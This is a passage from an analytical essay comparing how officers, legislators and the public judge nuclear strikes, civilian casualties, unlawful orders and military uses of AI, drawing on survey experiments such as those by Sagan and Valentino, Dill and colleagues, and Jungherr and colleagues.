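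But the samples are too small to show that public opinion stops mattering after a nuclear attack. A 10-point change among 103 MPs has a margin of error of about 19 points if opinion is evenly divided. About 280 of the American employees saw a poll, so their margin is about 12 points. Their result is consistent with either no effect or one as large as in the Iran scenario.

The poll had a clear effect in the India scenario, which also involved retaliation. Pakistan had dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, and respondents judged whether India's prime minister would reply with nuclear weapons. All three groups thought this significantly more likely when the poll showed 82% of Indians in favour than when it showed 82% against. Respondents seem to have thought that public opinion was more likely to push a foreign leader into retaliating than their own leader. If officials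 in a real crisis make the same assumption about an enemy whose public is angry, they may expect an attack that its leaders do not intend, and be tempted to strike first.

All these figures come from people responding to written scenarios, and a real war could make elites more hawkish or more cautious than they were in the experiment. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) notes that nuclear use is common in scenarios but has not happened in the dozens of real wars and crises involving nuclear states. It attributes the difference to scenarios' usual focus on military capabilities and deterrence, which is a reason to think the experiment overstates how many advisers would recommend a strike.

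Emotion may weaken elites' caution in a crisis. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that emotions bring an element of chance into nuclear crises that theories of rational calculation do not allow for. If officials hold back mainly because they have weighed the consequences, as the wargames suggest, their restraint depends on their ability to keep weighing them after an attack has killed thousands of their own people.

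### Do groups correct individual errors?

Leaders usually discuss a war with advisers before deciding, and a discussion might catch the mistakes that one frightened person would make. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large group experiments. Each concerned a bias that tends to make people more hawkish:

- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because the enemy made it.
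- Intentionality bias is assuming that other people's actions are deliberate, so that an accident looks like an attack.
- Risk seeking in the domain of losses is gambling to avoid a certain loss. A leader might reject the certain loss of 10,000 soldiers in favour of a strike with a 50% chance of losing none and a 50% chance of losing 25,000, even though the strike would cost 12,500 lives on average.

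Groups were as prone to these biases as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly from groups of equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups with similar members, though slightly more likely to disagree.

Groups are good at correcting errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If five advisers vote and each has an independent 30% chance of backing a bad option, a majority will back it only 16% of the time. If a shared bias raises each adviser's chance to 60%, a majority will back it 68% of the time, which is worse than one adviser deciding alone. Real advisers also persuade each other, but arguing helps only if someone sees the mistake.

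The finding covers three biases, and group discussion may correct ignorance better than it corrects bias. An adviser who knows that a strike would spread fallout over an allied city can tell the others, but an adviser who is free of a bias can't pass that on in the same way. Groups could therefore preserve the caution that Logan attributes to knowledge and still gamble too readily when they are losing. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer said that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine was going badly, and that group deliberation was unlikely to stop him.

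The mix of people in the group matters more than the experiments might suggest. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) studied 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' readiness to use force affects what the country does, even though the president has the final say. If they and Logan are both right, the advisers a president appoints in peacetime may affect nuclear restraint more than the number of meetings held during a crisis.

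## Who accepts more harm to civilians?

Officials may refuse a nuclear strike because they fear a nuclear reply. Refusing an attack that would endanger foreign civilians is a different kind of restraint, because those civilians can rarely strike back. It means giving up a military gain, or accepting more risk to one's own soldiers, largely for the sake of strangers.

Researchers know much more about the public's views on harm to civilians than about those of elites. They have studied officers, cadets and ordinary troops, but have hardly studied politicians.

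### Four countries and a laboratory in Libya

Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran the same survey experiment on American, British, French and Israeli citizens. In one scenario, which Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) describe in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, respondents read an invented newspaper article about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack that would kill about 3,000 people in the respondents' own capital. The government could attack the terrorists' laboratory with conventional weapons, which had a 45% chance of destroying it, or nuclear weapons, which had a 90% chance. Either strike would kill 2,700 people.

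The table shows how many deaths each choice would cause on average. The average for the capital is 3,000 multiplied by the chance that the laboratory survives.

| Choice | Deaths from the strike | Expected deaths in the capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Conventional strike | 2,700 | 1,650 | 4,350 |
| Nuclear strike | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |

For someone who counts every life equally, the nuclear strike is better than the conventional one and no better than doing nothing. Choosing it over the conventional strike is therefore evidence against a nuclear taboo, but it doesn't show indifference to foreign civilians. A better test of indifference is whether people still choose the nuclear strike when it kills more people than the alternative.

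In the United States, Britain, France and Israel, a majority or close to a majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones. Support fell when more foreign civilians would die as a side effect. Dill and colleagues concluded that people weighed consequences, and that absolute prohibitions on using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians had little effect on their answers. Israelis were the most hawkish, the French and Americans were about as hawkish as each other, and the British were consistently the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. Within each country, answers also depended on how much people valued compatriots over foreigners and how much they wanted to punish the enemy.

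Because publics differ this much, it is safest to compare elites with the public of their own country.

The article's headline also reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, said a nuclear strike would double the chance of destroying the laboratory. Battistelli and Farruggia object to this detail because it is likely to influence readers. Some respondents may have deferred to the officers, so the experiment may partly measure how the public reacts to military advice.

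Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland objected more broadly that ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States find fairly strong opposition to nuclear use. Battistelli and Farruggia think the polls and the experiments are both right, because polls measure opinions, which people form at a distance, while experiments measure attitudes, which are closer to emotional reactions. In their survey of 802 Italians in January 2025, 81% said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use, and 10% considered them appropriate in some cases.

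A simpler explanation is that the Italian question mentioned no benefit from using the weapons. It is easy to answer "always wrong" when the question describes no deaths that would result from not using them. The same caution applies to politicians' statements of principle, as Bram's experiments showed.

In the Italian survey, Battistelli and Farruggia also tested whether sex, age, education and political orientation predicted how people distinguished nuclear from conventional weapons. Only age and political orientation did. Education, which might explain some of the caution of German legislators and American strategists, made no significant difference.

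### Trading soldiers for civilians

Commanders can often protect their own troops by putting civilians at greater risk, for example by bombing a building that soldiers would otherwise have to search. Under the principle of due care, soldiers should instead accept some extra danger to spare civilians. Theories of public opinion usually predict that deaths in either group reduce support for a war. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) point out that these theories explain little about how people weigh soldiers' deaths against civilians' deaths. They studied this question with survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel.

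The balance can be described as an exchange rate, the number of foreign civilian deaths someone would accept to save one soldier. Suppose a ground raid would kill 10 soldiers and an airstrike would kill 100 civilians. Someone with a rate of 5 would accept at most 50 civilian deaths to save the soldiers, so they would choose the raid. Someone with a rate of 20 would accept up to 200, so they would choose the airstrike.

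Sagan and Valentino's findings in *Not Just a War Theory* suggest that most Americans would accept more than one civilian death to save one American soldier, but not an unlimited number. Most were willing to risk American soldiers' lives to avoid a larger number of civilian deaths. They were also less willing to kill civilians as a side effect when destroying the target would bring less military advantage, as proportionality requires. But in both judgements they heavily favoured protecting American soldiers. They also accepted civilian deaths more readily when the civilians sympathised with the enemy, although the law protects civilians regardless of their sympathies.

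The number of civilian deaths seems to affect support for military action more than sympathy for the victims does. In experiments by Johns and Davies, higher death tolls always reduced support by a moderate amount, across different scenarios. Neither the victims' religion nor descriptions that made them more human changed this effect much. Johns and Davies took this as a sign that people weigh losses against gains when they think about casualties.

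That weighing becomes less careful when the numbers are very large. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes part of the support for nuclear strikes to psychic numbing, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. This could explain why approval in Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario hardly changed when the death toll rose from 100,000 to 2 million. In the 2026 experiments, even people opposed to nuclear weapons accepted a strike more readily as expected American military deaths rose. Numbing and similar biases had the most effect on people with strongly punitive attitudes.

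### Does a reminder of the law change the answer?

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from Sagan and Valentino's Iran experiment with several variations, including asking some respondents about law and ethics before asking about bombing the city. According to UMass Amherst, those respondents were much less likely to agree to the attack, whether or not they knew the law or agreed with it. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians and prisoners in war, were also less likely to approve.

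Carpenter and Montgomery concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. In their reply, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino described the support they had found for such attacks as deeply troubling and said they had called for research on what might reduce it.

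The dispute is partly about which version of the question is closer to a real war. If people already believe that bombing a city is wrong and the Iran story distracts them, a reminder brings out their real view. But a reminder can also hint at the answer the researcher wants. And in a real war, citizens would hear the legal objections alongside reports of dead soldiers and a president's argument that the bombing would end the war sooner. Carpenter and Montgomery's result is therefore weak evidence of what the public would end up thinking.

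Officers hear the legal objections far more often than civilians do. American officers train in the law of war and have military lawyers to advise them on targets. If a single question about law can change a citizen's answer, constant reminders might make officers more restrained than the public even if the two groups started with the same values. In that case, some of the officers' restraint would depend on the lawyers and would shrink if a commander stopped consulting them.

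### How many civilian deaths are proportionate?

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked 234 American and Israeli military officers, 960 American citizens, and 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war how much civilian harm was acceptable in two wartime scenarios. In both scenarios, an attack on a legitimate military target would also harm civilians.

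Nobody knows the correct number, so the researchers judged the reliability of the answers instead. They looked for three things:

- convergence, or whether members of a group gave similar answers
- sensitivity, or whether answers changed with facts that should matter, such as the value of the target
- robustness, or whether people resisted biases that should not affect their judgement

The invented figures in this table show how someone can do well on sensitivity while the group does badly on convergence.

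| Civilian deaths judged acceptable (invented figures) | Minor target | Important target |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 2 | 10 |
| Officer B | 20 | 100 |
| Citizen C | 15 | 15 |

Both officers respond to the target's value, accepting five times as many civilian deaths for the important target as for the less important one. But one officer accepts ten times as many deaths as the other for either target. The citizen ignores the target's value and accepts more deaths than Officer A in both cases.

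Academics and officers were good at adjusting the number of civilian deaths they would accept to the target's military value, but the American public was not. Kertzer rarely found such gaps in how elites and the public respond, and this one concerns the central question in proportionality, whether the military gain justifies the harm. The result seems to conflict with *Not Just a War Theory*, where Americans did take the target's value into account. Both results may hold, because it is easier to notice that a minor target isn't worth many lives than to name a number of deaths and adjust it correctly.

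Despite their expertise, neither the academics nor the officers agreed among themselves on how many civilian deaths were excessive. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody could say what coefficient should convert military value into permitted civilian deaths. The law sets neither that coefficient nor a unit for measuring military value, so two officers who agree on a target's importance can still set limits ten times apart.

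Lawyers often assess an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. If reasonable commanders disagree this much, the test will excuse a wide range of attacks. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up by three of the researchers, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance, and proposes using virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead examine the procedure, including how the military reached its decision and whether it investigated the harm afterwards.

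The researchers also found that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. In *Kettles of Hawks*, by contrast, the Israeli public was more hawkish than the American public. The scenarios differed, so these results don't show that Israeli officers are more restrained than Israeli citizens. Still, differences between two countries' publics seem to be a poor guide to differences between their officers.

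Daniel Statman, another of the researchers, went further and described Israeli officers as far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their "international counterparts", but the study supports a comparison only with Americans. Statman also helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code. The officers answered before the October 2023 attack on Israel and the war in Gaza, so their answers don't show what they would accept after thousands of their own people had died or gone to war.

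### What training changes

If officers are more restrained than civilians, military training may be one reason. In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, Bell (2022) compared future US Army officers in three programmes that spend different amounts of time on the law of war. In *Can IHL Training Influence Military Conduct in War* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, he measures training intensity in hours. He classes the four-year military academy at West Point as high-intensity and the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students part-time at civilian universities, as low-intensity.

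Comparing new and graduating cadets within each programme helps to separate the effect of training from selection. In an invented example, 60% of new West Point cadets and 75% of graduating ones would accept extra danger to protect civilians, compared with 55% and 58% in ROTC. West Point cadets were already 5 points more restrained on arrival, so the 17-point difference at graduation overstates the effect of training. A fairer estimate subtracts ROTC's 3-point gain from West Point's 15-point gain, which gives an effect of 12 points for the more intensive programme.

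Bell concluded that intensive training can change what future officers consider acceptable. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon, Part I* points out that such socialisation includes the army's career rewards and punishments as well as lessons in law. An officer may therefore learn restraint because it is right, because it helps with promotion, or both.

Bell and colleagues found a partisan split over protecting civilians among cadets in 12 ROTC units, and training only partly removed it. An army that recruits mostly from one party may therefore keep some of that party's attitudes.

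Teaching methods also matter. Political Violence at Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* reports that, in Bell's surveys of soldiers in the Philippines and Australia, a mix of legal briefings, classroom discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best. Bell also tested what share of a soldier's peers (25%, 50% or 75%) had to hold a view to change the soldier's support for a hypothetical operation. Loyalty to comrades, which Australian soldiers call "mateship", can reinforce or undermine restraint, depending on what the comrades think. Bell's data also point to a risk of "ethical breakdown" under the strain of combat, which surveys of cadets cannot measure.

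### Soldiers and Marines in Iraq

In 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team went to Iraq, mainly to study combat stress. Its survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines included questions about the treatment of civilians.

| Share who agreed | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
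| Torture is acceptable if it would save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a member of my unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

Fewer than half of the soldiers endorsed treating civilians with respect, a rule their own army taught them. This does not mean that most rejected it, because respondents could also give a neutral answer. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. The true share is probably higher, because some soldiers will not admit to mistreatment even in an anonymous army survey.

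Most of these troops were not officers, and none were making decisions about air strikes. The survey also had no civilian comparison group, so it can't show whether troops were harsher than Americans at home. It does show that legal training alone is not enough. Over a quarter of the soldiers said they had faced ethical situations in Iraq where they did not know how to respond, although most considered their training adequate.

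Troops who had seen heavy combat, were very angry or had symptoms of mental illness were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. The survey cannot show whether combat caused the mistreatment, since harsh units may also get into more fights. If it did, combat may make people both harsher towards the civilians around them and, as the studies of veterans suggest, slower to support a later war.

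### Would troops refuse an unlawful order?

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse obviously unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. In June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty troops about this duty. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso reported the results that summer in The Conversation. Only 9% said they would obey any order, and another 9% did not know. When troops described in their own words what would make an order unlawful, the most common example was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned.

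The 26% is a minimum, because someone who wrote about torture or "obviously criminal" orders might well have agreed that harming civilians was unlawful too. The survey is good evidence that most troops know the duty exists, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise an unlawful order when they received it, since it might be a set of coordinates with a legal justification, or that they would refuse it in front of their unit.

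While 9% said they would obey any order, the share was far higher when the lab asked about a specific one. Carpenter and Santoso describe an experiment in which 69% of service members said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. When the researchers first asked them to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56% said they would obey. In the lab's other June 2025 survey, of veterans and serving personnel, the figure was 44%. The samples and questions differed, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole military.

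Many of those who would bomb the city may have thought the order lawful, and others may have assumed that commanders and lawyers had already checked it. To refuse, a soldier must judge the order unlawful and act on that judgement alone, risking a court martial if it is wrong. The 13-point effect of the reminder is still substantial. As in Carpenter and Montgomery's result for the public, thinking about the law beforehand made an attack on a city less acceptable.

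Troops' opinions can also become more cautious during a crisis. The share of active-duty troops and veterans who would restrict nuclear weapons to "extreme and limited circumstances", rather than leave them to the president's discretion, rose from 48% to 61% during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, according to figures from the same research quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American politics blog. Their own units had suffered few losses in that war. The experiments on the public suggest that opinion could have moved the other way if American troops had been dying in large numbers.

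### An indirect comparison

None of these studies used the same questions about civilian deaths for officers, politicians and the public. *Unreliable Protection* comes closest, but it covers only officers and citizens, and all its citizens were American. Other comparisons have to combine surveys that differ in wording, year and country.

| Research | Public | Military | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
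| *Kettles of Hawks* and *Inconstant Care* | Yes, in several countries | No | No |
| Carpenter and Montgomery | Yes, American | No | No |
| *Unreliable Protection* | Yes, American | Yes, American and Israeli officers | No |
| Bell's studies of officer training | No | Yes, cadets | No |
| 2006 survey in Iraq | No | Yes, soldiers and Marines | No |
| 2025 survey on unlawful orders | No | Yes, active-duty troops | No |

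The evidence on politicians comes from the German and British surveys about nuclear and chemical weapons, in which legislators were more reluctant than citizens. Many of these attacks would kill civilians, but the researchers did not vary the number of deaths while holding the weapon constant. Legislators might therefore have refused because of the civilian deaths, Russian retaliation or the treaty on chemical weapons.

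Legislators probably start out less supportive than the public, and their support probably falls by a similar amount as the death toll rises, because that is how they responded on other subjects. Officers may be different, since they were more sensitive than the public to a target's military value. An officer who would reject 20 civilian deaths to destroy a lorry might accept 200 to destroy an enemy headquarters, while a citizen who doesn't distinguish between the targets might refuse. Training officers to apply proportionality well therefore does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, particularly in a major war, when commanders consider many more targets important.

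## Do officers and officials accept autonomous weapons more readily than the public?

In the surveys about harm to civilians, a person always chose whether to attack, but an autonomous weapon makes that choice itself once someone has switched it on. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether officers and officials accept such weapons more readily than the public does. Researchers have surveyed thousands of citizens about them but far fewer officers and officials, and have almost never asked both groups in the same words.

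### Six military uses of AI

Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to rate six possible military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The polling company Ipsos finished the survey on 2 March 2026. Most of the reporting on how the United States used AI to choose targets in that year's air strikes on Iran came later, so opinion may have shifted since.

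Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not. In each set, one system analyses information, one recommends an action during combat, and one acts by itself. The nine-country figures in the table are simple averages of the national means.

| Use | Lethal? | What the AI does | Nine countries | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Analyses | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.50 |
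| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Recommends | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Analyses | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Recommends | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 5.40 |
| A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.98 |

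Respondents in every country rated the autonomous defence system the least appropriate of the six, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the middle as 3.5 in one place.) Taiwanese respondents were the most accepting, with an average of 5.06.

People seem to object mainly to the combination of lethal force and autonomy. The lethal use scores about 0.2 points lower than the non-lethal one when the AI only analyses information or makes recommendations, but 0.6 points lower when the AI acts by itself. Autonomy without lethal force draws little objection, and drones that jam communications score almost as well as software that recommends evacuation routes.

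Everyone rated the same six uses, so this was not a survey experiment. The uses also differ in more than lethality and autonomy. An evacuation route saves lives, for example, which may be why people like it. The figures are therefore a good guide to which uses people accept, but not to how much autonomy alone lowers support.

The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. British answers about the autonomous system had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.94. An even split across the seven points would give an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. British answers were therefore spread across almost the whole scale rather than clustered in the middle, and American answers were just as widely spread.

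About 12% of the sample rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% of respondents chose it for all six. People who gave no rating were more likely to be older, female, less educated and opposed in principle to lethal autonomy, so the averages probably overstate acceptance a little. For example, the 674 French respondents who rated the autonomous system gave it an average of 4.42. If the other 326 had rated it one point lower on average, the French average would be about 4.1.

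### Why the same people also say "never"

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether they agreed that "machines should never be allowed to make decisions about life and death without human ...". Agreement averaged 6.05 out of 7 in the United States, 6.13 in Britain and 6.17 in Germany, and was weakest in China, at 5.49. Yet the same Americans gave an average of 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, even though such a system would make life-and-death decisions.

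If the two questions measured the same opinion, the second answer should be close to the first one reversed. Reversing 6.05 on a 7-point scale gives 1.95, but Americans' actual rating was 2.4 points higher. That gap is more than twice the largest difference between any two countries on the autonomous system, which is 1.2 points.

Differences between the questions could explain the contradiction. Like the Italian question about nuclear weapons, the statement about life and death mentions no benefit from breaking the rule, so respondents can agree with it without giving anything up. The other question describes a defence system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is very different from a machine choosing which people in a city to kill. Jungherr and colleagues point out that an offensive weapon would probably have provoked more opposition on principle.

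A survey of officers can therefore find support or opposition depending on which existing question it uses. If officers' opposition to lethal decisions by machines scored 5.5 and the public's scored 6, officers would look more permissive. But if researchers compared officers' answers to the "never" question with the public's ratings of the defence system, officers would look far more restrained, whatever either group really thought.

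### What predicts acceptance

Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings and estimated how that average varied with other attitudes, allowing for country, age, sex and education. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy or helping governments manage crises. People who scored one point higher on that belief rated military AI 0.45 points higher, while people who scored one point higher on hawkishness rated it 0.17 points higher. Men rated military AI 0.10 points higher than women, and having a master's degree or higher made no difference.

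People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous are more anxious for their own country to have it if its enemies do. Another is that some people think AI is important, and so rate both its dangers and its uses highly. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

Opposition in principle to lethal autonomy did not predict respondents' average rating of the six uses, and it only weakly predicted their rating of the autonomous defence system. Respondents whose opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated that system 0.17 points lower on average, while those whose belief in AI's benefits was one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.74 points higher.

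These estimates can be used to guess how much officers would differ from the public because of their hawkishness, sex and education. Suppose officers score one point higher than the public on hawkishness, slightly more than the difference between the average Briton and the average German, and 90% of them are men, as in the Human Security Lab's sample of Americans with military experience. If they otherwise answered like civilians, their hawkishness would add 0.17 points to their rating of military AI, the larger share of men would add 0.04, and their degrees would add nothing, for a gap of about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale.

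If officers also rated AI's expected benefit to society one point higher than the public does, the gap in support would be about 0.65 points. If they rated it one point lower, they would be less supportive than the public. Officers' general views of AI may therefore matter more than their readiness to use force. This calculation assumes that the relationships found among civilians also hold among officers, and it covers average support for all six uses, not support for the autonomous system alone.

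Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, and the rest is among people within each country. Local threats explain some of the variation within countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more, while trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan.

### Is the opposition a matter of principle?

As with the nuclear taboo, some people may reject autonomous weapons however well they work, while others might accept one that proved accurate. Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey make this distinction in *Morally opposed?* (2026). As Jungherr and colleagues describe that work, some opposition comes from moral objections to removing people from life-and-death decisions, and some depends on what the weapon is expected to achieve.

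Horowitz had already found signs that many Americans belong to the second kind. In the experiments in his *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Those answers are at least ten years old, from before the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar and before most people had knowingly used an AI system. But the pattern resembles the one that Press and colleagues found for nuclear weapons, where a military advantage also raised support.

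The gap between officers and the public could change as autonomous weapons improve if one group has more people who reject them on principle. In an invented example, 25% of the public and 10% of officers reject the weapons on principle, and everyone else judges them by results. While the weapons are unreliable, nearly everyone in both groups opposes them, so there is little or no gap. If the weapons become good enough to persuade everyone who judges them by results, support reaches 75% among the public and 90% among officers. A survey that found no gap today would not rule out a 15-point gap later.

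Nobody knows what share of people really oppose autonomous weapons on principle. The three statements that Jungherr and colleagues used to measure principled opposition concern life-and-death decisions, ethical norms and whether lethal autonomous weapons are morally acceptable. None of them mentions how well the weapons work, so agreeing with them does not show that a person would still object if the weapons worked better than the alternatives. People's answers were only weakly related to their ratings of the autonomous defence system, which suggests that many hold the principle loosely or did not think it applied to that system. A 2022 study by Blair and colleagues similarly described many self-identified believers in the taboo against chemical weapons as "insincere".

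### How the public ranks other weapons

People can also object to a weapon itself, regardless of how many people it kills or how well it works. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) separated these influences with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults read about a conflict in which China and Russia confronted Japan over natural resources in the East China Sea, then compared pairs of possible American strikes on a weapons factory.

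Each strike had four features:

- the country attacked (China or Russia)
- the weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear)
- the chance of success (95% or 65%)
- the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount")

That makes 72 possible strikes. Each person judged ten pairs, rating their approval of both strikes and then choosing one. Because the features varied independently, a nuclear strike might kill "some" people and a conventional one "a massive amount". This separates the effect of the label "nuclear" from the effect of the deaths people usually associate with it.

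Deaths had the largest effect on support, and the chance of success mattered too. But the type of weapon mattered even when both were the same. Respondents most favoured cyber attacks, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear strike in 32.7% of the comparisons that included one, when they would have chosen it in about half if the weapon had been irrelevant. When the choice was between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one with only moderate odds, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike.

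Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf earlier found the opposite order for chemical and nuclear weapons among American and British citizens. Allison and colleagues suggest that people in that study may have linked chemical weapons with "rogue" states, which their own scenario did not mention. The gap between the two weapons in their results was also small, at 0.14 standard deviations. The public seems to dislike both consistently, but which one it dislikes more depends on the scenario.

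The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but its results suggest they could rank either high or low. Cyber attacks ranked highest despite being new, possibly because people think of them as precise and bloodless. Autonomous weapons might benefit similarly if people see them as accurate machines that keep soldiers out of danger. Allison and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that more precise weapons may be easier to use because they allow "moral disengagement". But people most disliked weapons they thought of as horrific, indiscriminate or illegal. If they see autonomous weapons that way, a treaty banning them might lower support further.

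The ratings that Jungherr and colleagues collected don't clearly fit either possibility. Most national averages for the autonomous defence system are slightly above the middle of the scale, so people treat it as more doubtful than other uses of AI but not as unthinkable. The two surveys used different questions, and the comparison would be much stronger if a future conjoint experiment assigned half of the strikes to a human operator and half to a machine.

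### Surveys of officials, cadets and engineers

Research on attitudes to AI has grown quickly, but little of it concerns weapons or the people who would use them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024. About 12% used survey experiments, and only 29 studies covered security, a category that includes facial recognition as well as military AI. Biały and colleagues searched for phrases such as "public perception" and "public opinions", so they would have missed some studies of officers and officials.

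The closest thing to a direct comparison is Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), which surveyed the general public, members of the military, policymakers and robotics researchers about lethal robots. Respondents found a human soldier the most acceptable agent in war, followed by a robot that acts as an extension of a soldier, and then an autonomous robot. Jungherr and colleagues found a similar ranking among the public in 2026, with autonomous lethal force again last.

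That agreement is more informative than any difference between the four groups in 2007. The survey was online and open to volunteers, so policymakers who took part may have had unusually strong views about robots, while volunteers from the public may have been technology enthusiasts. Differences between the groups could come from who chose to answer rather than what their jobs had taught them. Respondents in 2007 were also imagining a technology that hardly existed, while an officer answering today may have seen video of drones hunting soldiers in Ukraine.

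More recent surveys cover people with some authority or expertise, but not the people who would order an attack. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 690 American local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021). Officials who said they were more familiar with AI were more likely to approve of several uses, including military surveillance. But city and county officials have no say over war, and using AI for surveillance is different from letting it decide to kill. In the terms Jungherr and colleagues use, surveillance belongs with the analysis of satellite images, which the public already accepts.

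Familiarity with AI could make officers either more or less willing to accept autonomous weapons. If it affects them as it did the local officials, officers who use AI daily might approve of it more than citizens who know it mainly from films. But Logan found that Americans who knew more about nuclear weapons were less willing to use them. An officer who has watched a system mistake a tractor for a tank might likewise have good reason to keep a person in charge.

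In 2024, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about AI and future war. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed Australian officer cadets about the risks and benefits of autonomous weapons. Cadets' views matter because the youngest of them will command units in the 2040s, when these weapons may be common. But cadets have never had to answer for a machine's mistake, and neither study included a paired experiment with civilians.

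Machine-learning researchers are an elite with no say over war, but their willingness to work on weapons affects which ones governments can build. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed them for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents overwhelmingly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to work on other military applications, particularly logistics. The public also distinguishes between lethal autonomous weapons and other military AI.

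Even here, the comparison with the public is weak, because a question about whether fellow researchers should work on a weapon is partly about professional ethics. A researcher could think it wrong for colleagues to build autonomous weapons and still want their country's army to have them if its enemies did.

| Group surveyed | Date of study | What the questions covered | Main obstacle to comparing it with the public |
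|---|---|---|---|
| Public, military, policymakers and roboticists | 2007 | Lethal robots | Volunteers, and old answers |
| American local officials | 2021 | Several uses of AI, including military surveillance | No role in war and no question comparable to Jungherr and colleagues' autonomous system |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2021 | Whether researchers should work on weapons | The question concerns research, not use |
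| Australian officer cadets | About 2020 | Risks and benefits of autonomous weapons | No civilian sample |
| American cadets | 2024 | AI and future war | No civilian sample |

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare serving officers, senior officials and the public on the same question about lethal autonomous weapons.

### British MPs and an automated nuclear threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked legislators and citizens similar questions to test whether a nuclear threat is more convincing when a computer would carry it out.

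The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A threat to attack a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out might destroy the country that made it. A driver can solve the same problem by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, which makes it impossible to swerve. Handing a nuclear launch to a machine has a similar effect, because a computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to weigh them.

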